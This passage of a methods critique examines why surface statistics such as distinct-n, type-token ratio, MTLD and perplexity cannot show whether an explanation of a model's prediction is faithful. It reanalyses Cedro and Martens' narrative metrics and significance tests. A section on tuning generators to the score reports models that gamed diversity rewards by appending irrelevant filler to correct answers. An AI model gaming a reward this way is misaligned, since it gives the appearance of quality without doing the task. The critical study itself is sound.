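The researchers tested the formula on ten dialogue systems. Crowdworkers rated how diverse each system's replies were, and the adjustment raised the score's correlation with their ratings from 0.67 to 0.70 on one dataset and from 0.56 to 0.60 on another. These gains are small and come from only ten systems, and the workers rated diversity, not quality. The formula also assumes that all words are equally common. Liu and colleagues found that the adjusted score still fell as texts got longer in Twitter data.

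The adjustment barely changes the score of a single explanation. With the 30,522-word vocabulary from Liu and colleagues' experiments, the expected number of different words in a 115-word text is 114.8. The loan narrative's score changes from 0.643 to 0.645, and nearly all of the fall from 1.00 remains. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the adjusted score as independent of length and applies it to individual texts, but the score still depends on length in texts as short as most explanations. In a pool of 100,000 words the adjustment is large, because the expected number of different words is only about 29,400.

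The adjustment hardly changes distinct-2, even in a large pool. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which measures the diversity of ten answers to each prompt, squares the vocabulary size when it counts pairs. A vocabulary of 30,522 words gives more than 900 million possible pairs, so 100,000 random pairs would include only about five repeats.

To calculate the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), a program reads through the text and starts a new segment each time the type-token ratio falls below 0.72. It then does the same backwards. The score is the average segment length in words, so a higher score means more variety. *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010) compared MTLD with several other measures and found that only MTLD did not vary with text length.

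MTLD separates the two loan explanations clearly. In the forward pass, the description's type-token ratio falls below 0.72 after 27 words, then after another 20 and another 21. The narrative's ratio first falls below 0.72 after 53 words. It stays above the threshold for the remaining 62 words, so the program estimates how long that segment would have been. A score based on one complete segment and one estimate is not very reliable. For this reason, *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, applies MTLD only to texts of at least 100 tokens. The narrative would just qualify, but the description, with 70 words, would not.

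In *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, Bestgen tested ten measures on essays by language learners. MTLD largely removed the effect of text length, as did two measures that calculate the type-token ratio for a fixed number of words, either in a moving window or in random samples. But all three require an arbitrary choice of threshold or sample size, and Bestgen found that changing it can change which of two texts appears more diverse.

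A simpler remedy is to compare texts of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) ranks each text among others of its length and reports its decile. For the loan example, stopping the narrative after four sentences is enough. Those 69 words have a type-token ratio of 0.71, while the 70-word description has 0.40, so the gap is not a result of length. It is wider than the gap calculated from the full narrative's published ratio of 0.64.

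### When repetition helps the reader

*Words by the tail* describes a common assumption among linguists that high lexical diversity is "a good thing". It cites research in which listeners who fully understood a speaker found the speaker more credible and competent when the vocabulary was more varied. This suggests that varied wording makes a text more convincing, which could help an unfaithful explanation as much as a faithful one.

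*Use of Linguistic Complexity in Writing Among Chinese EFL Learners* describes repetition as a way to tie a text together and show readers what deserves attention. It also distinguishes repetition, which can be counted, from redundancy, which depends on what a reader perceives as unnecessary. Word counts measure repetition but cannot show whether a reader would find it redundant.

Explanations of predictions need repeated terms more than most prose does. If an explanation calls one feature "credit amount" in one sentence, "the sum requested" in another and "the loan" in a third, a reader may think that three separate factors affected the decision. Technical and legal writers keep their terms constant to avoid this kind of confusion. However, each repeated term lowers the diversity score.

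The loan explanations show both useful and useless repetition. The description has a distinct-2 of 0.62 and a type-token ratio of 0.40, compared with 0.92 and 0.64 for the narrative. Most of the description's repetition comes from two stock phrases, "most important feature is" and "with a SHAP contribution of", which occur five times each. These phrases are tedious, so the lower scores are fair.

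The narrative gets part of its variety by using several names for one thing. After stating that the credit amount pushes the decision towards bad risk, the narrative calls this effect "the initial financial concern" and later "the earlier negative signal from the credit amount". Replacing both with "the effect of the credit amount" would make the text easier to follow, because readers would not have to work out what the "concern" was. It would also lower the type-token ratio from 0.64 to 0.59.

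The bare list of features and values from which both texts were written scores highest on both measures. "Credit amount, EUR, age, housing, rent, purpose, car, sex, female" repeats no word, so its type-token ratio and distinct-2 are both 1.00. Anyone choosing among the three versions by these scores would give the applicant the list.

Cedro and Martens recommend a varied vocabulary because more different words then "need to be integrated into the discourse context", according to research they quote. That is extra work for the reader, so it could equally justify repeating a term. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) adds that diversity has several dimensions besides repetition, including the length of the text and how evenly its words are distributed. A single ratio combines some of these dimensions and leaves out others.

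### Counting verbs, connectives and cue words

Other statistics count particular kinds of words. Cedro and Martens calculated the shares of verbs, connectives (words such as "although" that link statements) and cause-and-effect markers in each loan explanation.

| Share of all words | Description | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 0.086 | 0.104 |
| Connectives | 0.071 | 0.096 |
| Cause-and-effect markers | 0 | 0.026 |

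The narrative scores higher on all three, as its style would suggest, but the matches are less convincing. The description's connective score comes from five matches in 70 words, although nothing links its sentences. The matched word is most likely "with", which occurs once for each feature. Across the six datasets, connective counts did not reliably separate the seven explanation methods (p = 0.10). On the Compas data on criminal reoffending, one template method had a higher share of both verbs and connectives than the storytelling method XAIstories.

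The causal count uses a list of 19 markers, such as "because", "due to" and "therefore". Cedro and Martens mention one match in the narrative, "as a result", but a share of 0.026 corresponds to three matches, and "in turn" and "therefore" are also on the list. In this narrative, "in turn" only introduces the next two features. The list includes none of the verbs that describe what each feature did to the prediction, such as "pushes", "pulls" and "outweigh".

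Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, applied cue-word counting more broadly. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 data about an image classifier's view of a street, including how important each feature was, and had them answer a car passenger's questions about it. From social science they took four properties of good explanations: social, causal, selective and contrastive. They measured three of these largely by counting words:

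- **Social:** greetings such as "hey", offers of help, closing words such as "welcome" and "enjoy", and pronouns. They also used a program that rates how positive a text sounds.
- **Causal:** words such as "because", "if", "influence" and "effect".
- **Contrastive:** words such as "different", "whereas" and "compared to".

Both models used many of the social cues, but the prompt had asked for friendly language and included a sample conversation. The sample ends by inviting further questions ("feel free to ask") and wishing the passenger a good ride. GPT-4's printed answer repeats the invitation almost word for word and changes only the final wish. The count therefore partly measured how closely the models copied the prompt. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze warn that too many polite phrases can become annoying, and that only a user study could establish how people respond to them.

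They also read the answers and found that causal wording was not always accurate. Contrastive words were frequent, but the contrasts varied considerably in quality. The weak ones did not explain what would have to change for the classifier to choose the other scene.

For selectiveness, they instead compared each answer with the table of feature importances to see whether it named the right causes in the right order. GPT-4 fully met the standard for the number of causes in 32 of 42 cases, and GPT-3.5 in 10. For the order of causes, GPT-4 did so in 32 cases and GPT-3.5 in 2. The two sets of answers barely differed on simple counts. Their median lengths were 44 and 45 tokens, and technical jargon made up 1.57% and 1.62% of the words.

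## Why a score computed from the text alone cannot show justification

A program can calculate perplexity or distinct-n without knowing which prediction the text explains. But an explanation justifies a prediction only if it correctly reports what led that model, with that input, to that output. The argument that a surface statistic cannot measure this has three premises:

1. A surface statistic depends only on the text (and, for perplexity, on the scoring model), so a text gets the same score wherever it appears.
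2. Whether a text justifies a prediction also depends on the input, the model and the prediction.
3. Some texts are right about one case and wrong about another.

It follows that a surface statistic will sometimes give a correct explanation and an incorrect one the same score.

Suppose two banks use different models to assess the same 22-year-old applicant, and both models predict that she is a good risk. In the first bank's model, her age has a SHAP value of −0.12, which counts in her favour. In the second bank's model, it has a value of +0.12, which counts against her, but other features outweigh it. The explanation "Age lowered the risk" is correct for the first model and wrong for the second, but its perplexity and word counts are the same in both cases.

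Suppose a test set pairs each explanation once with a case it describes correctly and once with a case it doesn't. Any rule based on a score computed from the text alone must assign the same label both times, so it is right exactly half the time. Combining several statistics does not help, because the combination still depends only on the text. A careful human reader who saw only the text would do no better. Real test sets are not built this way, but Cai and colleagues came close when they moved explanations from one image to another, and average perplexity stayed at about 53.

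Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, make the same argument about machine translation. Fluency can largely be judged from the translation alone, but adequacy, or whether the translation preserves the meaning of the original, depends on both texts. A fluent translation can leave something out or reverse a relation without any sign of it in the wording. Explanations are harder to check than translations because they must be compared with a computation inside a model rather than with another text.

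### Exchanging "raises" and "lowers"

Reversing every claim in a text need not change its word-count score. If every "raises" becomes "lowers" and every "lowers" becomes "raises", the text keeps the same length and the same pattern of repeated words, so a score computed only from these does not change.

- The text still has N words and the same number of different words, so the type-token ratio does not change.
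- Two word sequences match after the exchange only if they matched before it. The number of different n-word sequences therefore stays the same, as does the total, N − n + 1. Distinct-n does not change for any n.

The loan applicant's three largest SHAP values could be put like this: "Credit amount raises the risk. Age lowers the risk. Housing lowers the risk." The text has 8 different words out of 13 and 9 different word pairs out of 12, so its type-token ratio is 0.62 and its distinct-2 is 0.75. After the exchange it reads "Credit amount lowers the risk. Age raises the risk. Housing raises the risk." All three statements are now false, and both scores are exactly the same. (Changing only one of the words can alter the counts, as in the earlier example where a mistake introduced a new word.)

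MTLD and expectation-adjusted distinct do not change either, since they depend on the same pattern of repeated words. The share of verbs stays the same because both words are verbs, and a readability formula based on sentence length and syllables would give the same result because both have two syllables.

The two words need not be opposites. Exchanging "age" for "banana" throughout would leave distinct-n and the type-token ratio unchanged too.

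Most explanations express direction in more varied ways, so exchanging one pair of verbs would reverse only some of their claims. In the loan narrative from Cedro and Martens, exchanging "good" and "bad" reverses most of the claims. The narrative then gives the wrong prediction and has the credit amount pushing towards good risk, but its type-token ratio is still 0.64 and its distinct-2 is still 0.92.

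### Perplexity after a reversal

Perplexity usually changes after such an exchange because the scoring model gives "raises" and "lowers" different probabilities, but the change cannot reliably favour the correct version. Suppose the original text is correct at the first bank and has a lower perplexity than the reversed one. If the second bank's model has the opposite SHAP values for all three features, the original text is false there but still has the lower perplexity. The scoring model has no information about either bank, so it gives the lower perplexity to whichever version better fits the text it was trained on.

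Language models also have trouble with reversals when the facts are common knowledge. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT always gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one when the sentence had no "not", but when "not" was added, it always favored the completion that made the sentence false.

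Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions and then negated versions of the same questions. When a model had answered the original correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in about half of the cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it originally. This suggests that a familiar association can stay probable after a "not" has made it false, although the experiment did not measure the perplexity of explanations.

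### A text that explains nothing

The argument about the two banks concerns texts that are right in one case and wrong in another. Other texts fail in every case because they give no reasons, and a surface statistic could in principle detect these. Cedro and Martens wrote a deliberately empty explanation that tests this. It consists of statements such as "Feature X is important, feature Y is less important" and "the output follows the input", and names neither a real feature nor the model's prediction.

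| | Tautological text | Loan narrative | Loan description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of verbs | 0.19 | 0.104 | 0.086 |
| Share of connectives | 0.13 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Perplexity | 17.37 | 15.10 | 4.65 |

The tautological text scores higher than the narrative on distinct-2, verbs and connectives. The connective score comes from eight matches in 64 words, including "therefore", "because", "consequently" and "thus". Seven of the eight are used to present one thing as following from another, but the text contains no statement specific enough to have a cause.

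The narrative does score better than the tautological text on type-token ratio and perplexity. The gap in type-token ratio would be wider if the texts were equally long, since the narrative has almost twice as many words. A developer would have had to set the perplexity cut-off between 15.10 and 17.37 in advance to reject only the tautological text.

The word counts do worse when the tautological text is compared with the description. The description reports all five SHAP values correctly, but the tautological text scores better on all four counts. The description scores better only on perplexity, because of the repeated wording.

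Cedro and Martens designed the text to score well, so it shows that an empty explanation can get good scores, but not how often this happens. A language model asked to explain a prediction would rarely write anything so bad.

### Correlation among realistic explanations

A defender of surface statistics could reply that the scores only need to correlate with quality among the explanations that systems actually produce. A thermometer is useful to a doctor even though some illnesses cause no fever. The argument does not rule out such a correlation, and there is evidence of one for general text quality.

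In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, crowdworkers tended to give more probable sentences higher ratings, except among the most probable sentences, where ratings fell. Ordinary sampling from the model produced sentences that probable less than 0.5% of the time. But the workers were rating continuations of a passage, not explanations of a model's prediction, so the result doesn't show whether probable explanations are faithful to the model's reasons.

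Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had four language models explain correct SHAP tables. GPT-4o ordered the features most accurately, with at least 90% in the correct position in each run, but the background assumptions in its explanations had the highest perplexity of the four. Mistral Large had the lowest perplexity and placed 84% to 87% of features correctly. A developer choosing between these two models by perplexity would have picked the less accurate one. However, four models are too few to establish a trend, and the perplexity scores covered only the assumptions.

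Any correlation between fluency and accuracy also depends on which systems are compared. A weak language model may write broken sentences and also misread its SHAP table, so including it would make fluency look like a sign of accuracy. Most current systems write good English, and this source of correlation disappears when only such systems are compared. A correlation found in one collection of explanations is therefore a poor guide to another.

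### Giving the scoring model more information

A developer can make perplexity depend on the case by giving the scoring model the input and the predicted label, then calculating how probable the explanation is given both. The same text can then have different scores for different applicants, so the first premise no longer applies and the score is no longer a surface statistic.

A score conditioned on the case measures how expected the explanation is for that case. If the scoring model associates youth with risk, "Age raised the risk" may be the more expected statement about any 22-year-old, whether or not age raised the credit model's risk estimate. A conditioned score can also still favor repetition. The crowdworkers' sentences were scored as continuations of a given passage, and some of the most probable ones repeated it.

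One way to remove general expectedness is to calculate the explanation's log-probability with the label and subtract its log-probability without it. By Bayes' rule, if all the probabilities come from one consistent model:

log p(explanation | input, label) − log p(explanation | input) = log p(label | input, explanation) − log p(label | input)

The right-hand side measures how much the explanation raises the label's probability, so the score now measures support for the label. Suppose a model gives "good risk" a probability of 0.5 from the applicant's data, and 0.99 after also reading "This applicant is a good risk". The gain is log₂(0.99/0.5), almost the full 1 bit available, even though the explanation gives no reason for the label. *RORA* (2024) identifies this weakness in a closely related measure, on which an explanation can score well by restating the label.

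*REV* (2022) compares each explanation with a vacuous one that merely combines the input and the label in a statement. Only information beyond the vacuous version counts, so restating the label adds almost nothing to the score. An invented reason, such as a history of repaid loans, could still score well because it would be new information that supports the label.

A developer could also give the scoring model the SHAP table. A reversed sign in the explanation should then get a low probability, provided that the model relies on the table more than on patterns learned in training. Language models do not always do this. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave four models tables with reversed signs, between 15% and 31% of the signs in the explanations matched the original table, which the models had not been given. The usual error rate would account for about 4%. These models were writing explanations,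 not scoring them, but both tasks use the same probabilities.

Translation metrics have a similar problem. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, which scores a translation using both the original sentence and a human reference translation. Replacing the original with an unrelated sentence lowered the average score only from 0.88 to 0.84, while replacing the reference lowered it to 0.45. For a newer version, XCOMET-XXL, replacing the original lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.44, so a metric can learn to use the original sentence. The same test would work for explanations, by swapping in another applicant's SHAP table and measuring how much the score changes.

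### Filtering out broken text

Surface statistics can still serve the more modest purpose of detecting text that is too damaged to explain anything, and they sometimes detect damage that other methods miss. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that language models trained on a judge's scores often become more repetitive because judges overlook repeated phrases. Training the model Qwen3-4B with one existing method raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, while the paper's own method lowered it to 7.52. Some stories also contained meaningless strings of symbols. Perplexity might well detect an isolated string of this kind, which a repetition count would miss.

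*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* used a word-sequence count in this limited role. It trained a language model to give reasons for its answers and rewarded varied wording alongside plausibility, consistency with the correct answer, and the correctness of the model's own answer. Two of the faulty reasons in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023) show what the count can and cannot catch:

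- "Less resistance implies ease in ease in ease in cutting through" has 7 different word pairs out of 10, so its distinct-2 is 0.70.
- "Less resistance implies that the item would be difficult to cut through" repeats nothing, so its distinct-2 is 1.00, although the statement is false.

A filter that rejected the stuttering sentence at 0.70 would also reject the loan description, which has a distinct-2 of 0.62 and no errors. The texts differ greatly in length, so a developer would need separate cut-offs for different lengths and formats. Even then, a low score is only a reason to look at the text, and a normal score gives no information about whether the explanation is correct.

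### Tuning a generator to the score

A filter also works less well once a system has been adjusted to pass it. A developer can do this without training the system, for example by generating ten explanations and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity, or by revising a prompt until distinct-2 rises.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true goal across the behaviour of some starting system. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the starting system did. The correlation offers little protection against this, because optimisation produces outputs that were rare or absent when the correlation was measured. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) makes a similar point about learned metrics, which are reliable only for texts like those used to build them.

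Crowdworkers gave poor ratings to extremely probable sentences. Such sentences were rare in ordinary samples, but a system that searched for the most probable text would find them. Selecting explanations for low perplexity would probably favour stock phrases and familiar claims. Selecting them for high distinct-2 would discourage the repeated terms that help a reader follow the text. Cedro and Martens warn that maximising the word counts alone produces a string of varied words with no overall meaning.

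In experiments on mathematical and other reasoning tasks, models exploited rewards for variety, though the rewards were not always simple word counts. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that learned to solve a school mathematics problem correctly and then add irrelevant text, which raised its diversity score. When the researchers tried to prevent this by giving less credit for text unlike the question, the model added filler superficially related to the question. The problem did not occur when a separate model judged the whole response.

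*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) compared several ways of rewarding variety in responses. Rewarding it in all responses, or only in wrong ones, made the responses much longer and severely reduced accuracy. Adding a length penalty controlled the length, but accuracy remained poor. Rewarding variety only in correct responses avoided the problem, but this requires a known answer to check against. A developer tuning explanations would similarly need to check each explanation against the model it describes.

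## Metrics of narrative structure

Cedro and Martens used their tautological text to argue that explanations need different metrics, and they proposed seven. They based all seven on the view that a good explanation is a narrative, not a list-like description. A computer can calculate the metrics without a reference text or human raters.

The seven metrics are still surface statistics, so they cannot show whether an explanation is right about a particular case. They could measure something useful about how an explanation is written if narrative form helps readers and the formulas detect that form.

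### Four properties of a narrative

Cedro and Martens draw four properties from linguistics, psychology and philosophy:

- **Continuous structure:** each sentence builds on earlier ones, and connectives mark the links. Psychologists have found that a text is harder to read when it changes direction without a marker, and that connectives can shorten reading time and improve comprehension.
- **Cause-effect mechanisms:** the text says why the model made the prediction. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote that reciting earlier events explains nothing unless those events are causally relevant to the outcome.
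- **Linguistic fluency:** the text avoids repetitive, list-like phrasing. The supporting research holds that a familiar story pattern makes narratives easier to compose.
- **Lexical diversity:** the text uses a varied vocabulary and many verbs, which are more common in narratives than in informational texts.

These reasons are not equally strong. The research on connectives is about readers and bears directly on explanations. Salmon's condition applies to the events in an account, so adding "therefore" to the text cannot satisfy it. The point about fluency concerns writers, and the point about verbs helps identify a narrative but gives no reason to prefer one.

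There is good evidence that people understand and remember stories better than essays. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined 150 comparisons from 37 articles, with about 33,000 participants, and found an average advantage for stories of 0.55 standard deviations. But the stories in this research are about characters whose goals conflict, and Mar and colleagues class explanations with essays and manuals. They suggest that stories are easier partly because stories resemble everyday experience and arouse emotion. The loan narrative has no such characters, and its subject is a credit model's arithmetic.

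The experiments most like the loan example tried to keep the content the same in both kinds of text. Their average advantage was similar, at 0.57, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so we cannot tell from them whether telling the same facts as a story helps.

### Shuffling the sentences

The first metric tests whether a text depends on the order of its sentences. Cedro and Martens calculate the text's perplexity, put its sentences in a random order and calculate it again:

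continuous structure rate = (shuffled perplexity − original perplexity) / original perplexity

Shuffling the sentences of a narrative should raise its perplexity sharply, because a phrase such as "building on that shift" is hard to predict before the shift has been mentioned. Shuffling a list should raise it less. Length and repeated phrases affect both the original and the shuffled version, so comparing the two removes much of what makes ordinary perplexity hard to interpret.

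Shuffling the sentences raises the loan narrative's perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, a rate of 7.79/15.10, or 0.52. It raises the list-like description's perplexity from 4.65 to 6.49, a rate of 0.40. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from one random order out of the 720 possible for six sentences. The description is also ordered, since "the second most important feature" normally comes before "the third".

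### Variety divided by surprise

The second metric combines distinct-2 with perplexity:

fluency-diversity rate = (distinct-2)² / ln(perplexity)

A higher score is better. Repetitive text has low perplexity, which would raise the score, but it also has low distinct-2, which lowers it. Squaring distinct-2 penalizes repetition more heavily. The logarithm converts perplexity back into average surprise per token.

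For the loan narrative, the calculation is 0.92²/ln(15.10) = 0.85/2.71, or 0.31. For the description, it is 0.62²/ln(4.65) = 0.38/1.54, or 0.25. The narrative now scores higher, although its perplexity is more than three times that of the description.

No data from readers supports using the square. Without it, the narrative would score 0.34 and the description 0.40, so the ranking of the two texts depends on the exponent.

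### The decay rate

The other five metrics use the perplexity of the text up to the end of each sentence. Cedro and Martens expect perplexity to fall as context accumulates and then level off, so they fit a curve to these values:

perplexity after x sentences = A × rˣ + C

C is the level at which perplexity settles, and the fitting procedure caps C at the lowest observed value. A sets how far perplexity falls. The decay rate r, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess over C that remains after each additional sentence. A low r means that perplexity falls quickly, which they interpret as a sign that the sentences build on each other.

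Repetition also makes perplexity fall quickly, so Cedro and Martens divide r by the square of a word-count ratio. Each of the five metrics uses a different ratio, and lower scores indicate a stronger narrative.

| Metric | r divided by the square of | Loan narrative | Loan description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity-adjusted | distinct-2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Connectives-adjusted | share of connectives | 16.55 | 25.10 |
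| Cause-effect-adjusted | share of cause-and-effect markers | 222.57 | undefined |
| Type-token-adjusted | type-token ratio | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Verb-adjusted | share of verbs | 13.87 | 17.58 |

The fitted r is 0.15 for the narrative and 0.13 for the description, so the values in the first row are 0.15/0.92² and 0.13/0.62², apart from rounding. The description has no cause-and-effect markers, so its score in the third row would require dividing by zero. Cedro and Martens treat this as a meaningful result, because a text without such markers gives no causal account.

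The narrative scores better than the description in every row, but only because of the word counts, which Cedro and Martens had rejected as measures of quality when used alone. On r alone, the description does slightly better.

It is also doubtful that r measures how a text builds up. The perplexity after one sentence is so much higher than the later values that the fitted curve has to pass close to the first two points. If C is the lowest perplexity, r is then roughly the excess after two sentences divided by the excess after one:

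- For the narrative, (30.26 − 15.10)/(117.86 − 15.10) = 0.148, and the published value is 0.15.
- For the description, (65.44 − 4.65)/(491.33 − 4.65) = 0.125, and the published value is 0.13.

The remaining four sentences affect r mainly through C. The first value depends heavily on the length of the opening sentence. Without the words "for this applicant", the narrative's opening would match the description's, and its perplexity would be 491.33 instead of 117.86. If the later values also rose slightly, r would fall from 0.15 to roughly 0.04. All five metrics would then improve more than threefold, although the sentences would be no better connected.

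Cedro and Martens defend r by showing that the fitted curve explains at least 98% of the variation in perplexity for every method and dataset (R² ≥ 0.98). But the drop after the first sentence makes up most of that variation, so almost any curve that captures the drop will fit well. For the loan narrative, a curve with r = 0.15 explains more than 99% of the variation, yet it puts perplexity at about 15 after both the fourth and fifth sentences, when the actual values rose to 18.46 and 20.97.

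### Seven methods on six datasets

Cedro and Martens tested the metrics on explanations of random-forest predictions. The six datasets cover reoffending (Compas), diabetes, football (Fifa), credit risk (German Credit), stroke and student performance. For each one they took 30 cases, calculated SHAP values and generated explanations with seven methods:

- **TalkToModel** fills in a template and produces one long sentence.
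- **Templated Explanation** uses the same template but gives each feature its own sentence.
- **Explingo** shows a language model some examples of explanations. The examples are single sentences, so the output is too.
- **Explingo Zero-Shot** leaves out the examples.
- **Explingo Narratives** adds four rules to the prompt, one for each narrative property.
- **XAIstories** asks a language model to tell the story of a prediction.
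- **XAIstories Narratives** adds the four rules to that prompt.

GPT-4.1 wrote the language-model explanations, and Llama-3.1-8B calculated perplexity. The comparison used twelve metrics: the seven new ones, perplexity, distinct-2, the type-token ratio, and the shares of verbs and of connectives.

Cedro and Martens's published averages do not support their conclusion that the new metrics separate narratives from descriptions more reliably than the standard ones do. Distinct-2 alone separates the two template methods from the language-model methods by a wide margin on every dataset. The fluency-diversity rate, which includes distinct-2, also separates them, but narrowly, with a highest template score of 0.27 and a lowest language-model score of 0.28.

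Two of the decay metrics often rank the methods in the wrong order. The table compares Templated Explanation with the best language-model method on each dataset, and lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Connectives-adjusted: template | Connectives-adjusted: best language-model method | Verb-adjusted: template | Verb-adjusted: best language-model method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 23.70 | 55.42 | 7.11 | 12.10 |
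| Diabetes | 50.62 | 39.51 | 10.52 | 8.79 |
| Fifa | 122.43 | 67.43 | 18.11 | 13.78 |
| German Credit | 42.17 | 47.12 | 8.93 | 12.45 |
| Stroke | 43.88 | 54.45 | 13.05 | 13.91 |
| Student | 63.36 | 79.99 | 12.84 | 12.36 |

The template has the best connectives-adjusted score on four datasets and the best verb-adjusted score on three. Its average rank over the six datasets is 1.5 on both metrics, ahead of every other method. On German Credit it also has the best diversity-adjusted score, at 0.38, while the language-model methods score between 0.41 and 0.45.

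The formulas explain this result. Repeated wording gives the template a low r, and dividing by distinct-2 partly corrects for that. Dividing by the share of connectives or verbs does not, because neither ratio measures repetition. Connectives and verbs are about as common in the template as in the language-model texts. Most of the template's verbs are "is" and "has", which each occur once per feature and describe no events.

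The cause-effect metric has a different problem. Its score depends on a few occurrences of marker words such as "because" and "thus", and squaring the ratio magnifies the effect of each one. XAIstories, the method designed to tell stories, scores 299,401 on the Student data. Since r cannot exceed 1, a score that high means there was at most one listed marker for every 547 words. The explanations were only five sentences long, so most of them must have had no marker at all.

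### What the significance tests compare

Cedro and Martens ranked the seven methods on each dataset and used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed more than chance would allow. The ranks did for every metric except the share of connectives. They then compared the methods in pairs with the Nemenyi test. With seven methods and only six datasets, two methods must differ by about 3.68 places in average rank to count as significantly different.

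The treatment of missing values affects these results. Six of the new metrics need more than one sentence, so they cannot be calculated for TalkToModel or the original Explingo, and Cedro and Martens ranked both methods last on all six. On these metrics, 18 pairs of methods differ significantly, and all 18 include TalkToModel or the original Explingo.

Two of the 18 differences are between TalkToModel and Templated Explanation, which use the same template and almost the same words. Their explanations differ at p = 0.006 on both the connectives-adjusted and verb-adjusted metrics. These p-values are lower than those between TalkToModel and XAIstories (0.015 and 0.035). On these two metrics, dividing a list into sentences made at least as much difference as turning it into a story.

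The same issue affects the evidence for the four narrative rules. Cedro and Martens report that adding the rules to Explingo significantly changed its continuous structure rate (p = 0.007). But the original Explingo had no such rate and was automatically ranked last. Explingo Zero-Shot, which has no rules, also differs significantly from the original (p = 0.023), and the Zero-Shot and Narratives versions do not differ significantly (p = 1.00). Adding the rules to XAIstories made no significant difference on any metric, which Cedro and Martens attribute to its prompt already asking for a narrative.

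Single-sentence output can also score well on some metrics. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 versions of systems that turn SHAP values into prose for patients, clinicians and data scientists. They measured style with the moving-average type-token ratio and the share of repeated three-word sequences. Their version of Explingo had the least repetition and the third-highest variety, which they attributed to its very short texts, averaging 38 words, rather than to richer writing. They used these scores only to describe style and checked the content against the SHAP values separately.

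Another weakness of the Nemenyi test is that its result for two methods depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, give an example with 20 datasets. Method A beats method B by 30 points on ten of them and loses by 30 points on the other ten, so neither is better overall. Yet when three more methods are added, the test finds a significant difference between A and B. They also warn that adding weaker variants of one method can exaggerate the difference between that method and a competitor. Four of the seven methods in the explanation benchmark are variants that Cedro and Martens created.

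Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, such as the sign test, which counts how often one beats the other. With six datasets, no pair could reach significance on the sign test. Even if one method won on all six, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, and a simple correction for 21 pairs of methods requires a value below 0.0024.

### The tautological text on the new metrics

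Cedro and Martens do not report how their tautological text scores on the new metrics. Some of the scores can be calculated from the text's published statistics, and the calculations below are this report's own.

The tautological text's fluency-diversity rate is 0.94²/ln(17.37), or 0.31, the same as the loan narrative's. The paper gives no r for the tautological text, so the table lists the values of r for which it would score better than the narrative on the decay metrics.

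| Metric | Loan narrative's score | Tautological text scores better if |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-effect-adjusted | 222.57 | always |
| Verb-adjusted | 13.87 | r is below about 0.49 |
| Connectives-adjusted | 16.55 | r is below about 0.26 |
| Diversity-adjusted | 0.18 | r is below about 0.16 |
| Type-token-adjusted | 0.37 | r is below about 0.12 |

The first result holds for any value of r. The text has seven listed markers in 64 words, so even with r at its maximum of 1, it would score about 84, far better than the narrative.

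The published scores imply an average r of about 0.4 for the language-model methods on German Credit. With a similar r, the tautological text would score better than the loan narrative on the verb-adjusted metric and worse on the last three. The loan narrative is hard to beat, though, because its r is unusually low. On the connectives-adjusted metric, the tautological text would score better than the German Credit average of all five multi-sentence methods if its r were below about 0.66.

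These calculations show that the new formulas share the weakness the tautological text was written to expose, though they don't show that the text would win overall.

### Sensitivity to sentence order

The continuous structure rate reflects sentence order, which word counts largely miss. Shuffling the sentences of an explanation leaves its type-token ratio unchanged and affects distinct-2 only through the word pairs at sentence boundaries. A reader would notice the shuffling at once, and it often changes perplexity.

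Researchers have long used shuffled text to test measures of coherence. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (Laban, Dai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether language models assign a higher probability to an original document than to a shuffled version. The medium-sized GPT-2 did so 93% of the time on average across news articles, legislation and Reddit posts. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on the news articles (47%), so the result depends on the scoring model.

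The models did worse when the researchers shuffled blocks of five sentences and kept the order within each block. GPT-2's average accuracy fell to 78%, while people tested on the news articles still got 94% right. The models were therefore better at detecting bad transitions between neighbouring sentences than poor organisation of the whole text. Laban and colleagues add that much of what makes a text coherent does not depend on sentence order.

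Their test only identifies which of two versions is the original. Cedro and Martens go further and use the size of the rise in perplexity to compare different texts, with less convincing results. XAIstories has a lower continuous structure rate than Templated Explanation on Compas (0.13 against 0.15) and Stroke (0.22 against 0.24). On German Credit, the multi-sentence methods average between 0.18 and 0.27, while the loan description, a plain list, scored 0.40 in its single shuffle.

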